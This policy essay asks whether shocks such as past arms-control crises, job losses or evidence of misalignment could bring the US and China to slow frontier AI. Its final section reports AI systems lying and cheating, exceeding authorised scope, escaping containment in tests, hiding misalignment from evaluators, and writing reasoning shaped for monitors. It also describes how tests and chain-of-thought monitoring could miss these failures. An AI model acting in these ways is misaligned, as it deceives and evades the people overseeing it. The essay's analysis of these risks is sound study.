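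Test ban talks between the United States and the Soviet Union were stuck on inspections. In 1960 the United States wanted 20 a year on Soviet soil, and Moscow offered three. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew that offer, saying that the West only wanted to send in spies. The Cuban missile crisis did not settle the dispute. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts that in December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy that he would accept some inspections after all. But two months later the Americans were still asking for seven, and Moscow would go no higher than three.

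The negotiators eventually left underground tests out of the treaty because banning them would have required inspections. Countries can detect tests in the air or under water from a distance, but small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes. After dropping underground tests, the negotiators needed only 12 days in Moscow to finish, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

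The United States and Britain had proposed a draft treaty with this same scope in August 1962, two months before the crisis, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. Moscow accepted much the same offer nine months after the crisis, which makes the test ban the best evidence here that a shock can change minds. The crisis may not have been the only cause, because Moscow was also falling out with Beijing, which gave it another reason to improve relations with Washington.

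The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty addressed the public's main complaint, radioactive fallout. The Arms Control Association counts a record 178 tests in 1962, and protests against testing had gone on for years. The treaty did not slow the arms race much, since both sides kept developing weapons through underground tests. France and China never signed, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

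### The war scare of 1983 and the INF Treaty

In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet leaders already feared a surprise attack, and some of their forces went on higher alert. Historians still disagree about how close this came to war. The public knew nothing of the scare at the time, so it does not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, but it did influence leaders. Intelligence about Soviet fears reached President Reagan, and in January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech.

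The shock did not immediately help negotiations. That November, the Soviet Union walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles because the first new American missiles had arrived in Europe. Four years later, in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, the two countries agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, about 2,700 in total, and to let inspectors watch.

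The remedy was again an old one, since Reagan had proposed in 1981 that both sides give up their longer-range missiles of this type, and Moscow had refused. Besides the scare, agreement took a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and two years later stopped insisting that the United States first accept limits on missile defence. Both countries also kept thousands of nuclear weapons that could reach the same targets.

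Choussat and Khoja cite the late 1980s as proof that two hostile powers will open their most secret sites once they are frightened enough. American and Soviet, later Russian, inspectors visited each other's bases for more than two decades, although those visits have since ended. But fear was also high in 1983, before Gorbachev took power, and that year the Soviets walked out of arms talks. A government that counts on a shock to bring about an agreement might also have to wait for its counterpart to change leaders.

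### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In May 1985 three British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica, which blocks ultraviolet light, had thinned by more than a third each spring. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals found in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out.

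Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. But nobody predicted the ozone hole, and the research flights that tied it to CFCs were still under way when diplomats met in Montreal. So governments can act before a cause is proven. In this case, it was enough that a respectable theory already existed and that something alarming then happened that seemed to fit it.

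The diplomats could also build on a convention on protecting the ozone layer. They had signed it two months before the hole became public, but it set no limits on CFCs. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. Producers had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but shelved the work for lack of a market, which a treaty would create. The parties to the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out and gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply.

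The US government estimated at the time that the benefits of cutting CFCs would far exceed the cost, even if the United States acted alone. By that estimate, restraint was the better choice whatever other countries did. That is a much easier problem than an assurance game, which limits what the ozone case can show about AI.

### COVID-19 and research on dangerous pathogens

COVID-19 killed millions of people and dominated government agendas worldwide. Yet it led to no binding international limits on research that makes pathogens more dangerous, although many people suspect such research caused the pandemic. The Pandemic Agreement, which members of the World Health Organization adopted in May 2025, is mainly about preparing for outbreaks and sharing vaccines.

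DeLeo and colleagues, writing in the pandemic's second year, found that COVID-19 greatly changed what Congress and the press discussed, but they did not count it as a focusing event. It built up over weeks, experts had expected something like it, and it struck everywhere rather than in one place. This may have made it harder to learn from, but uncertainty about the virus's origin seems to be the bigger obstacle to limits on research. Restricting research is the remedy if the virus came from a laboratory, but if it came from animals, the remedy lies in wildlife markets and surveillance. American intelligence agencies are divided on the origin, mostly with low confidence in their conclusions, and China rejects a laboratory origin.

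China would also have had to agree to any treaty, and signing one that restricted such research might have looked like admitting responsibility. The United States could act alone. It had suspended federal funding for some of this research between 2014 and 2017, and in May 2025 President Trump returned to that approach on his own authority, cutting off American money for such work in China and certain other countries. When each side blames the other for a shared disaster, a national measure aimed at the other side is much easier to adopt than a joint one. An AI disaster that began in an American or Chinese company could also lead to national measures rather than a joint agreement.

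### What separated success from failure

The table shows four conditions that might explain the outcomes.

| Case | Who had to agree | What states could still use | How they could check | Remedy drafted before the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (failed) | Mainly two states | No other weapon like the bomb | Access throughout the Soviet Union | In outline |
| Test ban, 1963 | Three states | Underground tests | From a distance | Yes |
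| INF Treaty, 1987 | Two states | Other nuclear weapons | Satellites and inspectors | Largely |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | A few dozen states, few producers | Substitute chemicals | Production and trade figures | A framework without limits |
| Pathogen research after COVID-19 (no limits) | Every state with advanced laboratories | Safer research, with disputed value | Access to laboratories | National rules only |

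An agreement is easier to reach with few parties, but the Baruch Plan failed even though only two really mattered. Having a draft ready also helps, mostly by saving time. Moscow accepted the test ban and the INF Treaty a few years after rejecting much the same terms, which suggests that a government's refusal is a poor guide to what it will accept later. People drafting AI agreements now therefore have some reason for hope even if governments reject them at first.

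Substitutes seem to matter more. In all three successes, governments gave up something they could replace or do without. By agreeing in 1946, the Soviet Union would have given up its only prospect of matching the American bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe add that building up nuclear weapons brings little strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack, and they see no such plateau for AI. If they are right, each further advance in AI will be worth having, and agreement will remain as hard as it was in 1946. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would protect even the loser of an AI race, which suggests that agreement could be easier this time.

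Disputes over inspections stopped the Baruch Plan and nearly stopped the nuclear test ban, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections in the 1987 INF Treaty. That treaty eliminated a whole class of missile, so an inspector who found even one had found a violation. A ban on large training runs without permission would have some of this simplicity, unlike a limit on how much AI may help with research.

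An AI slowdown meets two of the four conditions reasonably well, since few states matter at the frontier and the drafts exist. Whether compliance can be checked is disputed, and whether today's AI is an adequate substitute for future AI depends on how much a government expects from the next generation of systems. But the three successes also required much less than a halt to frontier development would. A halt is closest in scale to the Baruch Plan.

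### Shocks that led nowhere

Three of these five shocks ended in agreed limits, but that doesn't mean 60 percent of all shocks do. Historians write about the Cuban missile crisis partly because of what followed it. If 100 shocks led to five agreements, and historians studied only those five and two famous failures, the success rate would appear to be 71 percent instead of the actual 5 percent.

Some less famous shocks did not lead to stronger arms control. In November 1979 and June 1980, American warning computers falsely indicated a massive Soviet missile attack. No treaty followed, and relations got worse because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan between the two alarms. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. The treaty that bans biological weapons still has no inspection system.

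States have also made agreements without a comparable crisis just beforehand, such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. To know how much shocks help, we would have to compare how often agreements follow them with how often agreements come about anyway, and nobody has a full list of either. Zaidi and Dafoe are similarly cautious about their own case. They regard it as a single observation that one large accident of history could have reversed, so they put more weight on how officials reasoned than on the outcome. The same caution applies to all five cases, which are better evidence about what gets in the way of an agreement than about how likely one is.

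### Restraining a source of growth

None of the technologies in the successful cases was driving the economy. Nuclear tests earned nobody a profit, and CFCs were a small part of the chemical industry. AI is already a major economic technology and is in the hands of private companies, and Zaidi and Dafoe list both facts among its differences from the bomb. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes AI as having the dangers of nuclear and biological weapons, but says that limiting it, as with environmental rules, may mean giving up short-term economic benefits. That would be a reason to expect weaker political will than the weapons treaties had behind them.

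Growth also funds opposition to a slowdown. Signé cites work by Khanal and colleagues, who call the big technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they influence which problems get attention, offer their own products as the solution, and lobby for the result. No weapons laboratory could do all three in 1963. DuPont could have done some of this in 1986, but it had less reason to oppose limits on CFCs because it had substitutes to sell.

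A slowdown would leave existing AI in use, so the economy would lose only future gains, which weakens part of the objection. Those gains could still be very large, and investors have already paid for some of them. Climate change is probably the closest comparison, because fossil fuels also power growth, and decades of scientific agreement about the climate have produced only modest restraint.

Governments can, however, sacrifice growth when a danger is immediate. In the spring of 2020 they closed large parts of their economies within weeks, without a treaty requiring it, and world output fell by about 3 percent that year. A lockdown protected the country that imposed it even if its neighbours stayed open, and governments expected it to be short. By contrast, a country that slowed AI development on its own would still face the risks from developers elsewhere.

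## Domestic instability from job losses

Mass unemployment could persuade a government to give up some of the growth it expects from AI, because the harm would fall on its own voters. The argument that this would lead to a coordinated slowdown has five premises:

1. AI takes over the work of many people faster than they can find other jobs.
2. These people, and others who fear they are next, blame AI.
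3. Their anger threatens those in power.
4. Leaders respond by slowing AI development, and do not merely compensate the losers.
5. Slowing down alone is costly, so they ask the rival to slow down too.

Choussat and Khoja base their argument partly on job losses. They expect AI that causes mass unemployment to create turmoil in both countries, whichever of them built it, so pressure to slow down could build in Washington and Beijing at the same time. Many Americans now blame AI for job losses, but few seem to have lost their jobs to it. Even if mass unemployment came, a government would have easier ways to respond than slowing AI development.

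### How far off mass displacement is

The American labour market looks fairly healthy. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, and unemployment stood at 4.1 percent, according to WSOC-TV's *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026). In the last week of November, 181,000 people filed new unemployment claims, the fewest since May 1969. An economist quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Unemployment Claims Tumble To 181,000, Lowest Since 1969* (2026) warned that claims are hard to interpret around Thanksgiving, but they had not exceeded 230,000 in any week of the year. People with jobs mostly keep them, but hiring is slow, so people looking for a first job struggle.

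Announced job cuts in November were only 6 percent higher than a year earlier. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) cites a count of 75,321, which was 71 percent more than in October, but October's count was low.

AI does not yet seem to be driving unemployment, since the rate has not risen most among people whose work AI can do. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, finds that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of the workforce most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. Only 5 percent of firms in a Census Bureau survey reported that AI had affected their employment, and as many of those firms had gained jobs as had lost them.

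SIEPR contrasts these figures with Amodei's prediction that AI could push unemployment to 20 percent. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so a rise from 4.1 to 20 percent would put another 27 million out of work, far more than the present data show.

They may still be a poor guide to the next few years, because most firms have barely started using AI. SIEPR notes that only about a fifth of firms use it by the Census Bureau's count, often for just one or two functions, and that the gains from personal computers took more than a decade to show up in productivity figures. But slow adoption would also give workers time to adjust. If AI displaced 27 million people over 20 years, that would be about 110,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off in an ordinary month. Over three years it would be 750,000 a month, and the argument for a slowdown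 depends on a pace closer to that.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence that AI is already reducing employment for some people comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP from January 2021 to June 2026. The firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The study sorted occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could help automate.

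Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the rest (89 percent of its starting level instead of 110). In July 2025 the gap was 15 percent.

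Older workers show no such gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 percent, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread displacement. The gap among young workers exists mainly because firms hire fewer of them, and it appears in occupations where people use AI more to do tasks for them than to help them do the work themselves.

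Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is smaller in national surveys.

Remote work is the main rival explanation. It makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, which gives firms a reason to hire experienced people instead. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. When Lambert and Schindler analysed the two factors separately, each appeared to have cut the junior share of new hires by around 5 percentage points by 2025. When they analysed them together, the effect of remote work remained and the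 effect of AI mostly disappeared.

Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reached a similar result by comparing younger and older workers in jobs equally exposed to AI. They attribute 64 percent of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic to remote work, according to The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for Youth Unemployment*. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming also doubts that AI is to blame, because junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. Interest rates were also rising by then.

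Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. The increase is real but not sharp, and EPI's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, whose work is much less exposed to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their gap persists when they control for remote work, and that it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. Remote work also doesn't explain why the losses are greatest where AI replaces tasks. But SIEPR reports that once Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for other shocks, the decline was not notable until 2024. AI therefore probably explains little of the early fall in junior hiring, and possibly much of the later fall. Lambert and Schindler's results don't rule this out, since they cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

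Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would be small compared with mass displacement. Suppose five million people aged 22 to 25 would have worked in the exposed occupations if employment there had kept pace. A 19 percent shortfall would be 950,000 jobs, or about 0.6 percent of the labour force, and some of the people who would have held those jobs will have found other work.

### Blame has outrun the evidence

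Whether economists ever settle this matters little politically, because many young people have already made up their minds. Fortune (2026) reported in May that 81 percent of Generation Z respondents in a Quinnipiac poll expected AI to reduce job opportunities. It also reported that enthusiasm for AI had fallen from 36 to 27 percent in a year in a Gallup survey of 1,500 young Americans. Older people worry too. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos survey of 4,446 American adults, 71 percent said they were concerned that AI would put "too many people out of work permanently".

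Companies encourage people to blame AI for job losses by citing it when they announce layoffs. SIEPR doubts these claims and suggests that some firms are cutting staff they hired during the pandemic, while others want to free up cash to invest in AI. When an employer cuts jobs to pay for data centres, the AI boom has caused the losses even though AI has not learned to do the work, and a slowdown might save those jobs.

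In a recession, people could blame interest rates, tariffs, immigrants or the president just as plausibly as AI. But AI is an easy target, since its developers keep predicting that it will destroy jobs.

### Disliking AI and voting on it

Far more Americans dislike AI than base their vote on it. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults, 50 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* cites a later finding that 26 percent of voters feel positive about AI and 46 percent negative, but also notes that AI doesn't appear in Gallup's latest list of the country's most important problems.

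Gallup asks people to name the most important problem in their own words, which may understate AI's importance because someone who lost a job to AI might well answer "unemployment". Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, and Xinhua describes inflation, not AI, as the problem the public wanted lawmakers to address.

McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, nevertheless predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He cites two studies that found the capabilities of leading models have doubled about every four months since 2024. If that continues, the best models by the election will be about 250 times more capable than those of spring 2026. He expects job losses, misuse by hackers and terrorists, and government surveillance to make AI a personal matter for voters, and says that Americans who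 lose their livelihoods will not be consoled by productivity figures.

The 250-fold figure is eight doublings, and it is little guide to job losses. Measures of this kind usually track how long a task AI can complete. A model that can handle a task 250 times as long does not displace 250 times as many workers, because firms still have to reorganise their work around it. McGuire's claim that an issue can suddenly become a major public concern is better supported. Hardly any Americans named the coronavirus as the country's main problem in February 2020, but almost half did by April.

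His forecast also gives only limited support to a slowdown. He thinks that both the near absence of federal regulation and "a draconian pause in AI development" are politically unsustainable. He recommends safety tests before deployment, income support and retraining for displaced workers, taxes on the gains from AI, and tighter controls to maximise the American lead over China. If he is right about the election, the winner could do all of this without China's cooperation.

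The job losses that AI seems to have caused so far are also a weak basis for a political movement. Graduates who can't find work have no workplace to organise in and cannot go on strike. But educated people vote and donate more than most, and many of the graduates' parents will share their anger. Layoffs among mid-career lawyers, programmers and accountants would threaten those in power much more, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of such layoffs yet.

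### What earlier job losses led to

The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimate that competition from Chinese imports eliminated between 2 and 2.4 million jobs in the United States from 1999 to 2011. The affected areas received more public money, but mostly through ordinary programmes such as disability and medical benefits, and little through the scheme Congress had created for workers displaced by trade. James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall found that members of Congress from harder-hit districts voted for more protection on trade bills but did not change how they voted on other issues. In 2018, nearly 17 years after China joined the World Trade Organization, the United States imposed broad tariffs on Chinese goods.

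So job losses did eventually lead to limits on their cause, but that cause was foreign, and a single policy could both limit it and punish foreigners. The companies most likely to displace American workers with AI are American. Slowing them down would restrain a domestic industry, and blaming China would be a reason to leave that industry unrestricted.

Industrial robots are a closer comparison. Carl Benedikt Frey and colleagues found that places with more robots swung further towards Trump in the 2016 presidential election. But he had campaigned against imports and immigration, and his government did nothing to restrict robots. Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik told Americans about a factory that was laying off workers, varied the reason, and asked what the government should do. Most of the stories made people want protection from imports, and only bad management made them more willing to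 compensate the workers. The experiment suggests that anger about lost jobs easily turns into anger at foreigners, but it doesn't show that people would have rejected a limit on machines, because that was not an option.

Workers have sometimes stopped or limited a technology directly. In 1830 English farm labourers destroyed hundreds of threshing machines, and the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale. The government still transported many of the rioters to Australia. In October 2024 American dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days, and the contract they later won limits automation. Trump supported them, saying that the savings from automation were not worth the harm to workers, and criticised the foreign shipping companies that wanted to automate. He has refused to put brakes on AI development, but he could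 still side with workers against particular uses of it.

Both groups won limits on deployment. Neither tried to prevent engineers from designing a better thresher or crane.

### Remedies that leave development alone

A government that faces angry workers can tax AI companies and give the money to people who have lost their jobs. It can also make firms report or justify layoffs, or require a human in certain roles. Brookings fellow Darrell West told Xinhua he expects Democrats to encourage companies to reduce layoffs linked to AI. These measures help workers sooner than a slowdown would and don't need Chinese consent, and AI companies could keep training more capable models. A politician who wants to calm the public before the next election therefore has good reason to choose them over a slowdown.

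Compensating displaced workers can give the government a reason to favor faster AI development. If a tax on AI profits funds the payments, a slowdown that reduces those profits also reduces the money for workers. Slowing the industry becomes harder as more people depend on the payments.

A weak economy would add to the pressure. Factories and construction firms added 196,000 of the 861,000 jobs the United States gained from January to October 2026, partly because of the AI boom. Spending on data-centre construction reached an annual rate of $105 billion in October, nearly double the rate a year earlier, according to WSOC-TV. If a slowdown in AI development cut this spending, builders and electricians would lose their jobs first, while the office workers AI had already replaced would stay unemployed. In a recession, a president might well subsidise data centres to restore growth.

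Opposition to data centres is the closest thing to a popular movement against AI development. The research group Data Center Watch estimates that local opponents had blocked or delayed projects worth $64 billion by March 2025. McGuire notes that some state lawmakers have proposed moratoria on new data centres, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a national one until strong regulations are in place. But most local opponents complain about electricity bills, water and noise, so a developer can often satisfy them by paying for its own power or building elsewhere.

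A long national moratorium would be different because it would limit compute. Suppose that each year companies would otherwise use four times as much compute for training, and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as productive, as Scher and colleagues estimate. Holding training compute constant would then cut the pace of progress by a little more than half. The effect would be smaller in practice because companies could put newer chips into existing buildings, build abroad, or move chips from serving customers to training. Moving chips to training would make AI scarcer and more expensive for users, so the moratorium might slow deployment before it slowed development.

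The best argument for a slowdown is that compensation addresses each wave of job losses only after it has happened. Suppose existing AI systems will displace two million people and the next few generations will displace another eight million. Slowing development could then delay or prevent four-fifths of the job losses. Voters who expected this might demand a slowdown, especially if taxes and retraining had already failed to keep up. However, a slowdown would not help the two million, who know they are affected, and the eight million it could help would know of the threat only from a forecast.

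Politicians can also combine logically unrelated demands. Sanders, whose staff warned in 2025 that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, supports both the moratorium and the bill to outlaw superintelligence. People angry about jobs could supply most of the votes for such a programme, even if people afraid of losing control of AI wrote it. This seems the most likely way for unrest to slow frontier development, but legislators could pass only the measures for workers, which are easier to enact.

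### When a government would need its rival to slow down

Banking offers a precedent for domestic anger leading to an international limit. After the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, Congress told regulators to make American banks hold more capital against losses. The banks complained that foreign rivals with less capital, above all Japanese ones, would undercut them, so the regulators sought a common standard. In 1988 a dozen countries, including Japan, agreed on one in Basel. After the financial crisis of 2008, which cost the United States more than eight million jobs, regulators raised the standard, and by then China was taking part.

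The Basel agreements required less of governments than an AI slowdown would. Each country's supervisors inspect its own banks, banks can keep lending while holding more capital, and nobody expected the country with the least cautious banks to gain military superiority. The agreements also limited the risks that had caused the crises. The equivalent for job losses would be a common limit on replacing workers, which would not restrict AI development.

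A government that wants only to protect jobs may not need to slow AI development. It can restrict how employers use AI, whoever developed it, and put tariffs on goods that foreign firms make more cheaply with AI. Choussat and Khoja are right that displacement could hurt both countries regardless of where the systems came from, but each country could prevent much of that harm on its own. Neither could do the same with a system that escapes human control or helps terrorists build a weapon. So if Washington asked Beijing for restraint after a wave of layoffs, it would probably do so because it feared what China might build, and the unrest would mainly have made it easier to win domestic support for American restraint. Beijing also fears unemployment and instability, and it too could respond by limiting deployment.

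## A national-security consensus that alignment is hard

If security officials in Washington and Beijing believed they were racing to build a superintelligence that would escape human control, they would have a reason to slow development itself, because protecting workers at home would do nothing against such a system.

Security officials, not only researchers, would have to believe specifically that neither country can reliably control the systems it is racing to build. Winning would then bring no usable advantage, because the winner could not count on its own system to obey. In the game described earlier, this belief corresponds to a higher chance of catastrophe and a less valuable lead.

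The belief that alignment is hard can produce a slowdown only if evidence of misalignment appears while people can still contain the systems that show it. The evidence has to convince officials, and they have to conclude that more time would help. Each government also has to know that the other has reached the same conclusion.

### Fear of the system and fear of its owner

Many officials already think AI is dangerous, but mostly because of what an enemy could do with it. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, warned that AI able to overwhelm the cyber defences of governments and businesses was months away. The alliance urged organisations to strengthen those defences, partly by using AI themselves (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*). An official who accepts this warning has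 good reason to want the best AI before anyone else has it.

Both fears lead to talk of "guardrails", so they are easy to confuse. Before the September talks with China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent previewed an agenda that included guardrails to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Rivals can cooperate on guardrails of this kind without either slowing its AI development.

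Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which has published a plan for a verified slowdown by the United States and China. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he finds it encouraging that the Trump administration moved quickly from opposing almost all AI regulation to restricting Anthropic's most advanced models. But the administration acted because it feared that people might get around a model's safeguards and misuse it. The episode shows that the administration can act quickly against a danger it recognises, but not that it believes alignment is hard.

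### What the evidence says about alignment

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has the most prominent signatories of any of these warnings, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They cite the lying and cheating described earlier, and add that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee. Nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably to supervise other AI. A misaligned system that helped build its successor could make the successor misaligned too.

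Chan and colleagues call the consequences uncertain and do not claim that alignment is impossible. They ask governments to prepare ways to pace automated research, including tools for verifying an international agreement, and to use them in response to new evidence about the risks.

Developers publish their own evidence. In October 2025 Anthropic judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk that misaligned actions by its model Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a later catastrophe. In September 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Officials will disagree about whether that decision proves that a leading company cannot control its best model or that testing works.

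Some results suggest that developers can reduce these failures. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained two models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. Covert misbehaviour in tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in the other. But the training also made the models more likely to recognise that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems have already beaten human experts on one safety research problem, so alignment work might speed up along with other AI research.

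Expert opinion is similarly divided. Aaron Scher, lead author of the draft agreement discussed earlier, told TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median surveyed AI researcher sees about a 10 percent chance that the technology kills everyone. His paper cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, which puts the median answer to that question below 10 percent. Across the survey's several questions about the danger, the median was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording.

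Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks such fears are overblown and that centralised control of AI is the bigger danger. More than half of the AI researchers questioned in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, 2026).

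The International AI Safety Report 2026 finds early signs in current systems of the capabilities relevant to a loss of control, but not at levels that could enable one, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026). An official could fairly cite this finding as a reason to wait, but another could reply that acting will be safe only while capabilities remain below those levels.

### What security officials believe

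Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 American security practitioners between April and July 2026. Most had worked in government, some as generals or senior appointees. The median respondent put the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 33 percent, although the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. Of those who estimated both the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they considered acceptable, 61 percent put the risk at or above the acceptable level.

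The sample probably exaggerates concern. The Institute for Security and Technology recruited respondents through professional networks, and 93 percent of them had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. It also had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. But the survey closed on 15 July, before the main disclosures about AI agents breaking out of tests. Its lead author is sure those incidents would have influenced the results, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*.

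Even this worried group does not share a consensus that alignment is hard. When asked for the top three threats from AI, 72 percent included misuse by adversaries and 39 percent included people gradually ceding agency to AI systems. Eighty-seven percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI will operate outside human control, but only a quarter saw a similar chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2050. Most of them apparently expect a loss of control to be survivable, which is a much weaker reason to give up a lead in AI than an expected catastrophe would be.

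Public statements by American security agencies are even further from the consensus. In its annual threat assessment of March 2026, the intelligence community calls China the most capable competitor in AI and warns that it aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. *USA:n tiedustelun uhka-arvio nostaa tekoälyn suurimmaksi uhaksi* (2026), from the Finnish outlet Verkkouutiset, reports that the assessment also says AI needs careful guidance before it is deployed, to reduce the dangers of its autonomy.

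The National Security Agency and its partners came closer when they listed "behavioral misalignment" among the risks of AI agents, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. But they advised against giving agents unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, which treats misalignment as something a careful user can manage. None of these statements says that both countries are racing to build something they cannot control, or that winning would therefore be worthless.

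When a reporter asked President Trump in September whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he said he had none and worried instead about failing to "win AI", according to Sanger and Volz in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*.

Chinese leaders use language that sounds closer to the consensus. The Center for American Progress notes that Xi Jinping called for keeping AI "always under human control" in a speech at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization. It suspects that the Communist Party worries mainly about an American company rushing out an uncontrollable model, because the party believes it has its own companies under control. An official who thinks this way accepts only half of the consensus, because he sees the danger in American models but not in Chinese ones. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a report that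 a model from the Chinese company Moonshot also escaped containment, so Chinese officials do have evidence from their own country. Kokotajlo thinks that China's leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously yet, and Xi's speech is not enough to establish what his military and intelligence services believe.

### Whether the evidence would come in time

Kokotajlo argues that the most dangerous failures may stay hidden. A model that understands its situation well could realise that its aims differ from its developers' and conceal the difference until it no longer needs to. Tests would then become less informative as models became more capable.

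Suppose officials think a new model has a 50 percent chance of being misaligned. If a test catches 80 percent of misaligned models and never fails an aligned one, a pass lowers that chance to 17 percent. If models have learned to hide their misalignment and the test catches only 10 percent, a pass lowers it only to 47 percent. A careful official would therefore still worry after a pass, but a president seems very unlikely to give up an American lead when the model has passed its tests.

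Some evidence may still come in time. Models will probably be able to misbehave seriously before they can hide it well, and the failures of 2026 suggest that the world is in that period now. But if developers respond to each failure by training until it disappears, they may have removed the fault or only its visible signs, and the OpenAI and Apollo results show how hard it can be to tell which.

Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 war games. In many, though not most, the players representing the United States and China agree to shut down AI worldwide, usually after a superintelligence has gone rogue. We cannot learn from a game how real governments would behave, and the people running these games have firm views about the danger. Still, the games illustrate how evidence strong enough to convince everyone might come too late to be useful.

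Automated research would leave even less time. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress could increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if early estimates of the returns to AI research hold and no other bottleneck appears. At that pace, if a government took six months to understand an alarming result and agree on a response, AI would advance in that time as much as it now does in five years.

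Officials also depend on companies for most of the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined the risk of losing control at four American companies. A METR evaluator writes in Planned Obsolescence that METR had to show in advance how each question related to misalignment, which left little room to discover problems it hadn't thought of. A friend of the evaluator compared the assessment to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. The companies could also redact what they had shared, so for months only a small group inside METR could discuss it.

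The evaluator also describes a problem with the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Researchers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Many companies say they try to limit the training pressure on it, because a model could learn to write what its trainers want to see, but several companies have reported training on it by accident.

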